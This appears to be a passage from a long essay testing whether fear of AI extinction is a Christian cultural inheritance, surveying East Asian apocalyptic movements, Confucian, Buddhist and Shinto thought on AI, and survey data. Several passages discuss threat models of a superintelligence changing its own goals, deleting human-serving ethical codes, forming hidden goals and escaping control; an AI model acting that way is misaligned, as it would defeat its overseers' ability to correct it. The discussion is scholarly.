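In 1892 Deguchi Nao, a poor widow in Ayabe, a town north-west of Kyoto, announced that she was possessed by Ushitora no Konjin, a folk god feared for bringing bad luck. Though barely literate, she wrote thousands of pages in his name, saying that the world would be torn down and rebuilt. Her followers founded Omoto, one of the biggest new religions in Japan before the Second World War.

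Nao's god and much of her language came from Japanese folk religion, but Christianity had been legal in Japan for almost twenty years by then, and Omoto later adopted ideas from many religions. Asano Wasaburo, who had taught English at a naval college, did more than any other member to fix a date, and he expected the great change in 1921. Police raided the movement that year and again in 1935, when they arrested its leaders and blew up its shrines.

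Aum Shinrikyo was much smaller and far more dangerous. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The founder, Asahara Shoko, drew on Buddhism, Hinduism and Daoism. The movement presented itself as Buddhist, but its main deity was the Hindu god Shiva, according to the encyclopedia article *Aum Shinrikyō*. At its height, the movement had about 11,000 members in Japan and many more in Russia.

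The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* shows how quickly Asahara changed. In the late 1980s he was optimistic that Aum could save the world, but in 1989 the movement published books that prophesied destruction and cited the Book of Revelation. He had also reinterpreted *poa*, a Buddhist ritual for helping a dead person's spirit reach a higher realm. When he ordered the murder of a member who wanted to leave, he called the killing *poa*. Nearly 1,500 years earlier, Faqing had reportedly treated murder as spiritual progress for the killer rather than the victim.

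Aum shows how dangerous end-time belief can be in a country with few Christians, but it isn't evidence that the belief developed there independently of Western sources. Asahara used Revelation and was also interested in Nostradamus, the sixteenth-century French astrologer whose supposed predictions for 1999 were the subject of a Japanese bestseller in the 1970s.

### Korea's great opening

Koreans shared secret prophecies about the fall of their ruling dynasty long before they had new religions. The best known are the *Jeonggamnok*, a group of texts mentioned in court records as early as 1739 (Lee 2025, *The Landscape of Last Days Foretold by Religions*). They foretold that the ruling Yi family would lose power after 500 years and that a family called Jeong would found a new capital at Mount Gyeryong. They also listed ten places where people could safely wait out the disaster.

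Some people took this advice literally. In 1899 a Seoul newspaper complained that believers had gone into the mountains without grain or salt and died there. Most who had left their relatives to look for a refuge came home having wasted everything they owned. Others thought the upheaval was about to begin, so they saw no point in having property and spent their lives doing nothing. The newspaper was hostile, but this is how one would expect people to act if they really believed.

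In 1860 Choe Je-u, a scholar's son from south-east Korea, said God had spoken to him. He called his teaching Donghak, or Eastern Learning, in contrast to Western Learning, which meant Christianity (CESNUR). Officials thought it sounded suspiciously like Catholicism, partly because he used the Catholic name for God, and they executed him in 1864.

*Gaebyeok*, often translated as "great opening", had meant the creation of the world. Baker and Heo (2018), in *Kaebyŏk*, find that Choe was the first Korean to use it for a future re-creation. In 1894 his successors' calls for reform led to an uprising, and China and Japan sent troops (Maxwell School, *Salvation through Dissent*). The rebels also had grievances against corrupt officials, so prophecy does not explain the whole uprising.

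After the defeat, some former Donghak believers turned to Gang Il-sun, also known as Jeungsan, who preached from 1901 until his death in 1909. They saw him as the ruler of the universe in human form and as Maitreya. According to CDAMM's *Jeungsando*, one present-day branch has about 100,000 followers in South Korea. They believe that the earth's poles will shift, a world war will begin in Korea, and a mysterious disease will spread from there across the world for three years and kill four-fifths of humanity. They expect only people who chant a particular mantra to survive. They believe a paradise on earth will follow, but that the universe will return to its earlier state after 64,800 years.

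That figure is half of 129,600 years, the length of Shao Yong's cycle, so this Korean apocalypse draws partly on Confucian arithmetic. *JeungSanDo and the Great Opening of the Later Heaven* lists Roman Catholicism among the movement's sources, along with Daoism, Buddhism, Neo-Confucianism and Korean shamanism. The prediction about the poles goes back to a nineteenth-century Korean who revised the *Book of Changes*, but the movement's current leader has also written about the American psychic Edgar Cayce.

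After Japan annexed Korea in 1910, the colonial government punished prophets for disturbing public order, spreading rumours and insulting the Japanese emperor. Many had foretold Japan's defeat and a new kingdom at Mount Gyeryong. Lee finds that prophecy could also encourage submission. The *Jeonggamnok* contains the obscure phrase "profit lies in *gunggung euleul*". Some readers combined the four characters of *gunggung euleul* into one meaning "weak", and took the phrase as advice to stop resisting and live submissively.

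### Separating the independent cases

| Movement or teaching | Date | Main sources | Expected event | Independent of Christianity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow Turbans | 184 | Daoism, the calendar | A new heaven replaces the old | Yes |
| Li Hong | 4th–5th centuries | Daoism | Floods and disease kill unbelievers | Yes |
| Prince Moonlight | 4th–7th centuries | Buddhism, Daoism | Disasters, then a saviour in China | Yes, in its early texts and revolts |
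| Final age in Japan | From 1052 | Buddhism | Buddhism enters its worst period | Yes |
| Shao Yong's cycle | 11th century | Confucianism, the *Book of Changes* | Living things disappear, then return | Almost certainly |
| White Lotus sects | From the 14th century | Buddhism, Daoism, perhaps Manichaeism | Disasters, then a third age | Mostly |
| *Jeonggamnok* | By 1739 | Geomancy, dynastic prophecy | The dynasty falls amid disaster | Probably |
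| Taiping | 1850–1864 | Christianity, Chinese tradition | God's kingdom on earth | No |
| Donghak | From 1860 | Korean and Chinese traditions, Catholic terms | The world begins anew | Doubtful |
| Omoto | From 1892 | Japanese folk religion | The world is rebuilt | Doubtful |
| Jeungsan | From 1901 | Daoism, Buddhism, Confucianism, Catholicism | Disease kills most people, then paradise | No |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 1980s–1995 | Buddhism, Hinduism, Revelation | World destruction | No |

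A movement whose founder had read Revelation can't show whether people expect the end of the world without it. He may have got the idea from Revelation, or he may have had it already and liked finding it confirmed. Such movements have to be left out, just as a study of whether non-smokers get lung cancer has to leave out smokers.

People who want to refute the cultural-origins claim often cite the Taiping and Aum, because they are famous and killed people. A defender can reply that Hong, the Taiping leader, thought he was Jesus's brother, and the whole argument then seems to fail. Lists of modern movements have the same weakness. *The Millenarian Myth Ethnocentrized* (Pokorny, 2020) discusses eight East Asian groups, but the oldest dates from 1916, and two, the Unification Movement and the Church of Almighty God, grew out of Christianity.

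Before 635, China already had several movements that expected an imminent end, so the early cases alone refute the claim that Asian cultures have no such expectation. The later cases show that people in East Asia could find such ideas persuasive even when some of the ideas came from abroad.

The encyclopedia article *Millenarianism and Millenarian Movements* says that early contact with Zoroastrians may have influenced Buddhist belief in Maitreya, and many scholars think that Zoroastrians also influenced Jewish ideas about the end times. If both are right, the Chinese and Christian saviours have a common Iranian source, which doesn't support the claim that the idea is Western.

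The defender can more fairly reply that few people in Beijing today have heard of Li Hong, so his story can hardly make them afraid of AI. But few software engineers in California have read 4 Ezra, so the same reasoning should exclude forgotten scriptures as an explanation in America. The defender therefore needs evidence about what people living now believe.

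## What harmony and relational ethics say about dangerous AI

Some contemporary philosophers argue that people who see humans as one part of a larger order, related to everything else in it, have less reason to see a more capable machine as an enemy. This is a better argument than the claim that China and Japan lack end-time stories, because it doesn't require denying that people there have imagined the end of the world. Liang Fang's remark to the New York Times about the unity of heaven and humanity is a short version of the philosophers' argument.

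A belief of this kind could lead someone to conclude that AI will be harmless, that people ought to build it to live alongside them, or that fear is a poor attitude to take towards it. Only the first conclusion contradicts the AI catastrophe argument, because the other two don't predict what AI will do. To support the first, a philosopher has to reject at least one of the argument's premises about capability, unintended aims, loss of control and a lethal outcome.

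### The unity of heaven and humanity

In Chinese philosophy, "heaven" usually means the power or pattern behind the natural world, and *tian ren he yi* is the doctrine that heaven and humans form a unity. In *Context and Inquiry*, her introduction to a collection of essays on AI and Chinese philosophy, Bing Song (2021) traces this way of thinking to the *Book of Changes*, an ancient divination text that groups heaven, earth and humans together.

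Zhang Zai, an eleventh-century Confucian, described the unity as a family. He wrote that heaven was his father, earth his mother, other people his brothers and sisters, and all things his companions. More than four centuries later, Wang Yangming wrote that a humane person feels alarm for a child about to fall into a well, pity for a frightened animal and regret even for a smashed tile, because they all form one body with him.

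These passages are about how people should treat other things. Wang didn't expect the tile to feel anything for him in return. An AI built by his admirers wouldn't share his sympathies unless they managed to build those sympathies into it. People who warn that AI could have unintended aims doubt that anyone knows how to do this.

Counting AI as part of nature doesn't make it safe either, since tigers and smallpox are part of nature too. According to the *Daodejing*, the founding book of Daoism, heaven and earth are not humane and treat all things as straw dogs, which people made for sacrifices and then threw away. Dong Zhongshu, a Confucian scholar of the second century BCE, taught that heaven did care about human affairs and sent disasters to warn bad rulers. For him, the unity of heaven and humanity was a reason to heed warnings.

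Philosophers also disagree about whether AI is part of nature. Liang thinks it is, and therefore counts it as a companion. An essay in Noema, an American magazine, describes AI as not a "natural" development, so that respect for nature is a reason to guide it and sometimes to suppress it. The essay adds that many philosophers in China want to do this. The same doctrine can therefore support either companionship with AI or restrictions on it, depending on whether AI counts as part of nature.

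The Noema essay still finds "much less panic" about AI in China than in the West. It suggests several reasons, including that the *Book of Changes* has accustomed people to uncertainty and that Chinese traditions encourage them to improve themselves before blaming anything else. But being used to uncertainty can keep a person calm whether or not the danger is real. The essay also reports that many Chinese philosophers doubt that machines will ever surpass human intelligence. That contradicts the capability premise, but it's a judgement about machines that a Western atheist could also make.

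### Confucian role ethics

Role ethics is the Confucian view that people become who they are through their roles as children, parents, friends and officials, and that a good life consists in living those roles well. The name is modern, and the American philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont made it popular. In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, Duke Jing of Qi asks about government, and Confucius answers that the ruler should be a ruler, the minister a minister, the father a father and the son a son. The duke agrees, saying that otherwise he might not get to eat, even if he had plenty of grain.

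The duke had reason to worry, because some of his ministers were becoming more powerful than him, and one of their families later took over the state. A role protects other people only as long as the person holding it fulfils its duties. The AI catastrophe argument is that AI could likewise become more powerful than the people it serves and stop serving them, which Confucius would have recognised as a political problem.

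Chenyang Li, one of the philosophers in Song's collection, wants to give AI a place in the Confucian moral order. Mencius taught that people should be affectionate to their families, care about other people and appreciate things. Li would class AI among the things, and would raise its standing if it became able to make ethical decisions. Song suggests judging a machine's intelligence by how well it fits into human relationships. She likes a test that the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 2018, in which a robot must help someone live at home independently and with dignity. These are sensible ideas about how to treat and assess AI, but even excellent care from a robot that depends on its employer wouldn't show what the robot would do once it no longer depended on them.

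A Confucian can also fear AI. In *請孔子來教AI做「人」* ("Ask Confucius to Teach AI to Be Human"), a column for a Taiwanese newspaper, Chen Li-heng writes that he has always feared AI and supports international limits on it like those on nuclear weapons. He wants *ren*, the Confucian virtue of humaneness, to be the underlying logic of every AI. He concludes that people would have nothing to fear from a superintelligence that had a sense of decency and shame and wanted to help the public.

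Chen is describing alignment, the attempt to make AI pursue the aims people intend. Almost everyone who warns of extinction would welcome a reliably humane superintelligence. They worry that engineers don't know how to build one, and choosing the right virtue doesn't solve that problem.

### What the philosophers in Song's collection believe

Song's collection came out of 18 months of discussions between Chinese philosophers and AI scientists, which began in late 2017. Most of its nine contributors know the doctrines of harmony well, and seven of the nine take a fairly definite view of advanced AI.

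| Contributor | Background | View of advanced AI | Premise denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan Chunsong | Confucian | Conscious robots might choose their own goals and use their superiority to protect them | None |
| Zhao Tingyang | Political philosophy | AI that can reflect on itself could lead to humanity's self-destruction | None |
| Li Chenyang | Confucian | AI could be a companion within the moral order | None |
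| Zhang Xianglong | Confucian, phenomenology | Deep learning contains "the seeds of consciousness", so people should tame AI with kindness | None |
| Robin Wang | Daoist philosophy | Human-like intelligence is still a long way off | Capability, for now |
| Liu Fenghe | Buddhist | Machines can never have a consciousness of their own | Perhaps unintended aims |
| Gai Fei | Daoist religion | Superintelligent beings could resemble the immortals and help humans transcend their limits | Lethal outcome |

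Wang's view is about timing, and she wrote before ChatGPT. Liu argues that machines' abilities extend human ones and could never arise without a person to start them. But a chess program can beat people without being conscious, and a forest fire started by a person can still get out of control.

Gai comes closest to predicting that AI will be harmless. She thinks superintelligence could speed up humanity's search for immortality, and imagines a new class of heavenly beings called "Digital Celestials". Her optimism doesn't depend on people controlling such beings, and she doubts that trying to give a superintelligence human values would achieve much, because we know so little about how consciousness arises. She hopes for a Daoist counterpart to Ray Kurzweil's Singularity, one that includes immortality without Christianity. People who take the extinction argument seriously would find this hope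 alarming.

Song suggests that people in China aren't panicking "perhaps" because Chinese traditions don't put humans at the top of the universe. If people have always shared the world with immortals, spirits and other beings, a more capable machine needn't mean disaster. Her caution is justified. According to the Noema essay, a human-centred outlook is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China. If that's right, the traditional outlook can explain only part of the calm. It also can't explain why Gan, who was brought up on the same classics, feels what Song calls "concern and horror".

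### Zeng Yi on living with AI

Zeng Yi, the Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher whose motto was "Better slow than sorry", wants humans and AI to live in harmonious symbiosis. Liu Chao Lab's *From “Values Calibration” to “Shared Values Calibration”* describes his proposal to give AI emotion, empathy and altruism, and to treat it as a partner with a higher status than a tool.

Zeng proposes this because he thinks AI could be dangerous. In slides for his talk *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he describes moving from preventing risks to improving symbiosis, and asks what would happen if an AI that could evolve by itself exploited human limitations, changed its own goal, or destroyed humans without their noticing. In the People's Daily interview that China Daily published in English, he warned that even small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values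 could lead to catastrophe. He also expects the usual method of training AI to give answers that people rate highly to fail for superintelligence. In April 2026 he appeared on US Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on existential risk from AI, according to AI Frontiers.

Zeng accepts all four premises as real possibilities. His symbiosis is a plan rather than a forecast, so it isn't evidence that Chinese thinkers don't share the fear. Some Chinese writers who share the concern do give it lower priority. *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023) grants that a superintelligence might regard humans as ants and compete with them for resources, but treats the dangers of present-day AI as more urgent.

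The philosopher Xia Yonghong wants symbiosis to replace alignment. In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Xia bases the relationship between humans and AI on mutual benefit and mutual recognition. Mutual benefit works well between partners that need each other, such as the fungus and the alga in a lichen. It's less clear why a machine that could run its own power stations would keep cooperating. Zeng's answer is to make the machine altruistic so that it would cooperate anyway, but that requires solving the alignment problem first.

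### Buddhist interdependence and AI alignment

Buddhists teach that everything depends on causes and conditions. The formula in the early discourses is that when this exists, that comes to be, and when this ceases, that ceases. The Indian philosopher Nagarjuna, who probably lived in the second century CE, concluded that nothing, including the self, has a fixed nature of its own. A person who clings to the self and puts its interests first is therefore mistaken about reality.

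This doctrine does not imply that things turn out well. In the story of the king who gave nothing to the poor, each event depends on an earlier one, from poverty to mass killing. If AI did kill everyone, a Buddhist could describe the disaster in the same terms.

The idea of interdependence is more useful as advice to designers. In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), Thomas Doctor and colleagues connect intelligence with the range of things a being can care about. They suggest that designers could learn from the vow of the bodhisattva, who promises to relieve the suffering of all beings.

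Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues made a more detailed proposal in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (2025). They want AI to watch its goals as they develop (mindfulness), avoid holding any goal too rigidly (emptiness), stop treating others as opponents (non-duality) and try to reduce suffering everywhere (boundless care). When they prompted AI models to reflect on these principles, the models' average score on a safety test rose by almost one standard deviation. The models also cooperated far more in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

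These results show that AI models respond to instructions about compassion, which is useful but not very surprising. They don't show that a much more capable system would stay compassionate after learning to rewrite itself. Another problem is that an AI designed to hold all its goals lightly might also hold the goal of protecting people lightly. The proposal starts from the fear that AI will improve itself unpredictably and form hidden goals, so it is a Buddhist response to the AI catastrophe argument and denies none of that argument's premises.

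### Shinto and robots

The best-known argument about Japan comes from Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. In *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* (2018), he attributes the difference partly to religion and partly to the history of industrial-scale slavery. He writes that "spirits live in everything", including rocks, tools and homes (quoted in *Robot Dialectics*, Oxford Political Review, 2019). This belief is animism, which people in Japan associate with Shinto, the worship of spirits or gods called *kami*.

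The opening of Ito's essay *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, carried by MIT Media Lab, describes how a Japanese city registered the cartoon robot Astro Boy as a resident. The blog New Savanna (2022) recalls Frederik Schodt's account of Shinto ceremonies held when early robots arrived on Japanese assembly lines. But Shinto priests also bless cars and building sites, and Europeans break bottles of champagne on new ships, so a ceremony for a robot doesn't show that people trust it.

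A spirit in a machine may be hostile. Motoori Norinaga, the eighteenth-century scholar who wrote the most famous definition of *kami*, applied the word to anything with extraordinary, awe-inspiring power, explicitly including evil things. In a medieval Japanese tale, the *Record of Tool Spirits*, households throw out their old tools at the end of the year. Furious at being discarded after years of service, the tools turn into demons and start killing and eating people. Prayer eventually subdues them, and they become Buddhists. In this story, animism makes tools more frightening because they can resent how people treat them.

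Ito cites *Neon Genesis Evangelion* as a cartoon that made Japanese children dream of becoming cyborgs. Viewers may well have loved the machines, but the story isn't reassuring. A disaster has already killed about half of humanity when the series begins, and nearly everyone dissolves into a sea in the 1997 film that ends it.

The part of Ito's explanation about slavery has nothing to do with gods. The word "robot" comes from a Czech word for forced labour, and the robots in Čapek's play rise against the people who exploit them. If Westerners fear robots because their ancestors feared slave revolts, the fear comes from a guilty memory of real events. Green Shinto's *Robot animism* (2019), a reprint of Ito's essay on a blog devoted to Shinto, shows that sympathy with animism doesn't guarantee optimism either. In his introduction, the blogger writes that human survival is "looking increasingly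 doubtful", though his reason is the damage people do to the planet.

Critics call the Shinto explanation Orientalist. The literary scholar Edward Said used that word in 1978 for a Western habit of describing Asia as a single, unchanging opposite of the West. In the 1990s David Morley and Kevin Robins wrote about "techno-Orientalism", which portrays the Japanese as unusually close to machines. The claim that the Japanese love robots because of their ancient religion fits this pattern, since it explains a modern industrial society by its old beliefs. Japanese writers, including Ito, can repeat the stereotype too.

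This criticism is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it doesn't refute the Shinto explanation, just as calling AI warnings religious doesn't refute them. A competing explanation of the same facts is a stronger objection to the Shinto explanation.

Japan's postwar economy offers one explanation for why people there liked robots. In the late 1960s its factories were growing so fast that they ran short of workers, and the country admitted few immigrants. Kawasaki started making robots under an American licence in 1969. Large companies that promised lifelong employment could move a welder to another job when a robot took over his work, so unions had less reason to object. On this account, people liked robots because robots had arrived when the country needed them and few people had lost their jobs to them.

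Comparing Japan with South Korea helps to decide between these explanations. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 1,000 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in South Korea in 2023, more than twice the figure for Japan. South Korea has no Shinto tradition of its own and roughly a quarter of its people are Christians, but it makes many cars and electronics. A country can therefore fill its factories with robots without Shinto, although the number of robots doesn't show how people feel about them.

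### Zhao Tingyang and Xunzi on human values

Zhao Tingyang, another Beijing philosopher, disagrees with Zeng. Bertrand (2026), in *What’s left for us after AI?*, reports Zhao's view that teaching AI to share our values may be "a suicidal mistake". In a translated passage from a 2025 talk, posted by nfultz (2026), Zhao calls human nature selfish, greedy and cruel, and argues that an AI aligned with it could become dangerous by imitating us. Zhao (2019) had already written that AI would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values, because all hostility is based on them.

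Zhao therefore advises against giving AI the emotions that Zeng wants it to have. In his chapter for Song's collection, he adds that a self-aware superintelligence would probably delete any ethical code that served only human interests, much as people remove a computer virus. He thinks that if such a machine appears, we can only hope it has no desires. He cites the Monkey King, the hero of a classic Chinese novel, who kept threatening heaven until he became a Buddha.

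Ding translated an earlier essay by Zhao in *ChinAI Newsletter #14* and asked in the title whether he was "The Bostrom of China". Zhao also proposed practical measures: making energy so abundant that humans and AI would not compete for it, building in a mechanism to destroy any AI that tried to change its own programming, and creating a new worldwide political order. He has since argued that the only sure protection is to stop developing AI that can reflect on itself.

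Zhao bases his case for limits on the *Book of Changes*, the same work that Song and the Noema essay use to explain Chinese calm about AI. He takes from it the principle that people should invent things to keep life going, so they mustn't build anything that could end it. He does connect AI to medieval Christianity, but as a source of the danger rather than of the warnings. He thinks the religious quest to understand God's creation led to the ambition to remake human beings and create new ones.

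He thinks a machine is dangerous only if it becomes self-aware, and hopes that one without desires would leave us alone. This is a weak point in his argument, because a machine could pursue a goal relentlessly without feeling anything, like the enchanted broom that fetches water in Norbert Wiener's example. The AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is dangerous even though it is indifferent to people.

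Confucians have argued about human nature for more than two thousand years. Mencius thought people were naturally inclined to be good, while Xunzi, who lived in the third century BCE, thought their nature was bad and that goodness came from deliberate effort. He compared people to crooked wood that a carpenter must steam and press to make straight. Xunzi could have agreed with Zhao that a machine shouldn't simply copy us, but he had more faith in training, so he might have told engineers to copy the standards people use to correct themselves.

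Xunzi also rejected the idea that heaven responds to human conduct. He wrote that its course is constant, whether a sage king or a tyrant rules. He admired people who understood the division between heaven and humans, and wanted people to manage nature's resources instead of waiting for its favour. He was one of the three great early Confucians, but his views give little support to Liang's explanation.

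### Choosing one doctrine to represent a civilisation

Anyone who explains a country's attitude to AI by its philosophy has to choose which one. Ammar Younas, a philosopher in Beijing, draws on several. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025), he argues that people from different cultures should work out the ethics of AI together, and that many cultures don't treat a powerful newcomer as a catastrophe. He concedes that there are legitimate risks, so he is mainly arguing that panic is a poor response.

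Younas's examples are less comforting than he suggests. One is the Dajjal, a deceiver who in Islamic tradition appears before the end of the world, and Muslims pray for protection from him. Younas also mentions the dinosaurs as powerful creatures that came and went without a moral apocalypse, but they still went extinct. His other evidence counts against a deep split between East and West. He finds that more than 100 statements of AI principles, collected in a database from governments, companies and institutes around the world, largely agree on safety, fairness and responsibility for the long term.

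Doctrines of harmony are just as easy to find in the West. Song herself points out that the ancient Greeks wrote about harmony, and Francis of Assisi praised Brother Sun, Sister Moon and Mother Earth in a hymn that sounds much like Zhang Zai. A culture can have such a doctrine without its people being relaxed about superintelligence.

China's classics also contain suspicion of machines. Bertrand retells a story from the *Zhuangzi* in which an old gardener waters his vegetables by hand. When a visitor describes a labour-saving device, the gardener says he knows about it but would be ashamed to use it, because people who rely on machines develop a "machine-heart", a mind that is always calculating. The philosopher Liu Yongmou similarly worries today that people will become like machines. A writer who started with the gardener's story could present China as the civilisation that distrusts technology.

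Chinese confidence about AI could also have sources outside the classics. Bell (2026) notes in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction* that China's political system is officially Marxist, and that both the Marxist and Confucian traditions are "diverse and complex". During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, the Communist Party promoted the slogan that man must conquer nature. This is nearly the opposite of Zhang Zai's family of all things, but it would explain the confidence at least as well. People who expect to conquer nature may also expect to control a computer, like the woman in Beijing who told Lily Kuo that the authorities could always cut off the electricity.

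## Whether religious background predicts fear of AI extinction

If the cultural-origins claim is right, religious background should help predict who fears extinction from AI. Researchers have to test this by asking people rather than by reading scriptures and philosophers, because many people don't hold the views their traditions teach. The claim leads to three predictions about what they will find.

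1. Within one country, Christians fear AI extinction more than other people do.
2. Asian societies with many Christians, such as the Philippines and South Korea, fear it more than their neighbours do.
3. Governments in countries with a Confucian tradition, above all China, show little concern about it.

If all three failed, the idea might still have begun among Christians centuries ago, but religion would not explain who fears AI today.

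The ideal survey would ask the same people about their religion and how likely they think AI is to kill everyone. Most researchers have instead asked about AI in general, and a person can be anxious about AI because of lost jobs or fake videos without having thought about extinction.

### Religious people's attitudes to AI

Several surveys have found that religious people are warier of AI. *God or the Machine?* (2026) covers two of them. One measured anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, and the other measured how far 411 religious Americans saw AI as a threat. In both, more religious people had more negative attitudes. The American Bible Society surveyed 2,506 American adults in January 2024 and found practising Christians more sceptical of AI than the public as a whole, according to Christian Today's *Practising Christians more sceptical of artificial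 intelligence* (2024). According to *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Kozak and Fel studied Polish university students and found that strong believers seemed more prone to fear of AI than other students.

These surveys took place in countries where most religious people are Christians, so they can't show whether Christians are more afraid than Buddhists or Hindus. The American survey in *God or the Machine?* tested three possible reasons for the wariness: moral progressivism, the belief that God created humans in his own image, and dislike of "playing God". None of these is a belief about the end of the world. A Christian who thinks people shouldn't imitate their creator has a religious objection to AI, but it comes from Genesis rather than Revelation, and it would apply even if AI were perfectly safe.

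*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* also cites a contrary result from Karatas and Cutright, who found that thinking about God makes people more willing to accept recommendations from AI. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) notes that religious chatbots are popular and suggests that religiosity may make people both warier of chatbots and more open to moral advice from them.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) fits the cultural-origins claim less well. It surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public on what governments should do about AI systems that have experiences of their own, such as feeling pain. Among the public, more religious people gave more support to regulating and banning such systems. AI researchers are some of the people whose warnings the claim is supposed to explain, and the more religious ones were more likely to want governments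 to encourage the development of these systems. This doesn't show that religious researchers are unworried about extinction, because an AI can be conscious without being lethal.

### Belief in the end of the world and concern about global dangers

The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues addressed the question more directly in *End of world beliefs are common* (2026). Their main survey covered 1,409 American Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelicals, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third expected the world to end in their lifetime.

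*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study that measured five beliefs about the end of the world: how soon it will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much control the person has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to read about one of five kinds of danger. Participants rated how serious the danger was and how much of it they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as martial law or spending 10 percent of America's GDP.

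StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that beliefs about the end of the world accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in how serious people thought the dangers were, and about 16 percent in how much risk they would tolerate. That is a sizeable effect for a survey of attitudes, but the figures cover all five kinds of danger. Only about a fifth of the participants, or roughly 280 people, would have read about technological dangers, which included disinformation as well as AI.

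People who thought the end of the world was near saw the dangers as more serious and supported stronger action, while those who thought God would cause it supported weaker action. Evangelicals and Muslims scored high on both beliefs, so their religion may both strengthen and weaken their support for action. They were also more inclined to think that the end would be good. Billet told DW that people who expect to help bring about a utopia afterwards can tolerate threats that distress others.

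People who warn of AI extinction typically think that it could happen soon, that humans would cause it but can prevent it, and that it would be terrible. Evangelicals also think the end is near. Every group, including evangelicals, thought humans have an important part in what happens to our species, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. People who warn about AI are closer to the nonreligious participants on whether God will cause the end and whether it will be good, but those participants expected the end later than any other group.

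The survey also can't show which belief came first. Someone who already fears AI has good reason to say humans will soon end the world, so the fear may have produced the belief.

A defender of the cultural-origins claim could reply that the claim does not imply believers would be the most afraid. According to the secularization thesis, fear of AI is what remains of Christianity after people stop believing in God. Upbringing would then matter more than present belief, and an atheist raised by evangelicals should be more afraid of AI than an atheist raised by atheists. Researchers could test this by asking people about their childhood religion.

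Anyone who defends the claim still has to accept that test, because if people can get the fear from Christian parents, a church they have left, or just living in America, no survey of Americans could count against the claim.

### Buddhists and Christians on AI

Billet's participants were all from Abrahamic religions or none. Laurence Tamatea, a sociologist of education in Australia, compared Christians with Buddhists using what they had written online. *If robots R-US, who am I, Online 'Christian' responses to artificial intelligence* (Tamatea 2008) found that most of the Christian writers feared AI and expected a hellish future, and some took it as a sign of the end times. *Online Buddhist and Christian Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (Tamatea 2010) used posts on AI and Buddhism that he found by searching Google's web pages and discussion groups between June and October 2007. These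 writers mostly weren't afraid and expected life to go on much as before.

The Buddhist posters argued mainly about whether a machine could be conscious. They quoted the Dalai Lama, who had said he couldn't rule out a stream of consciousness entering a computer. One thread debated civil rights for androids, with calls to free them. A poster on another forum worried that scientists making artificial life might produce dangerous bacteria or viruses, but suggested that people wait and see.

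The cultural-origins claim predicts this contrast, but the evidence is thin. Tamatea couldn't check whether the writers were really Buddhists or Christians. He found far fewer Buddhist opinions than Christian ones, and he studied how people wrote about AI, not how common each view was. Many of the Christian fears also had little to do with extinction. Some writers thought creating AI was sinful, and others expected a totalitarian state or global corporations to use it to control people.

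Tamatea suspected that most of his Buddhist posts came from Westerners. If he was right, the posts are weak evidence about Asia. They might still be evidence about the effect of religion, since the two groups would have grown up in similar countries and differed mainly in their beliefs. But Western converts often choose Buddhism partly because they think it fits well with science, so they may have liked technology before they converted. If many of them grew up as Christians, their calm is also evidence against the idea that people keep the fear after giving up the faith.

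*My Boss the Computer* (2021) surveyed 1,015 international students from 48 countries, including Buddhists, Muslims and Christians, about how they felt about AI managing people at work. Buddhist students were the least worried and Muslim students the most. In both groups, more religious students tended to be more worried, while very religious Christians were, if anything, slightly less worried.

That last pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if the cultural-origins claim were true, but it is too uncertain to count for much. The estimated effect of religiosity among Buddhists was −0.15, where a negative number means more worry, with a margin of uncertainty of 0.19, so the true effect could easily be zero. Worrying about an AI boss is also very different from fearing that AI will kill everyone. And students who share a religion often come from the same few countries, so a difference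 between Buddhists and Muslims may partly be a difference between, say, Thailand and Indonesia.

None of these studies both measures views on extinction and separates religion from nationality, so the first prediction has not been tested directly.

### Whether Japanese people like robots more

Geraci and many other writers think Japan's religious traditions help explain why its people welcome robots, a view Joi Ito popularized by citing Shinto. These writers assume that Japanese people like robots more than Westerners do, which researchers have tested for two decades.

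Christoph Bartneck and colleagues checked this in 2005 by giving people from several countries a questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots. The Japanese participants worried about robots' effect on society and about becoming emotionally involved with them. In 2007, Bartneck and colleagues ran a larger survey of 467 people from seven countries, recruiting about half through online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. Americans had the most positive attitudes and Mexicans the most negative, so the widest gap was between two mostly Christian countries.

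Because people may not admit or know how they feel about robots, Karl MacDorman and colleagues in 2009 used a test that measures how quickly people pair pictures with words, on the theory that people are faster when they already associate the two. They compared academics at an American and a Japanese university. The Japanese academics had much more experience with robots, but both groups had warmer associations with humans than with robots, and both linked weapons more strongly with robots than with humans.

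These studies are old, and their samples were small or unusual. More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (Frimpong, 2024) reviews 150 publications and attributes Japanese optimism to a culture of harmony and familiarity with robots, but a review of existing writing can't test that explanation. The review was also limited to sources in English, a serious limitation for a study of how fears differ around the world.

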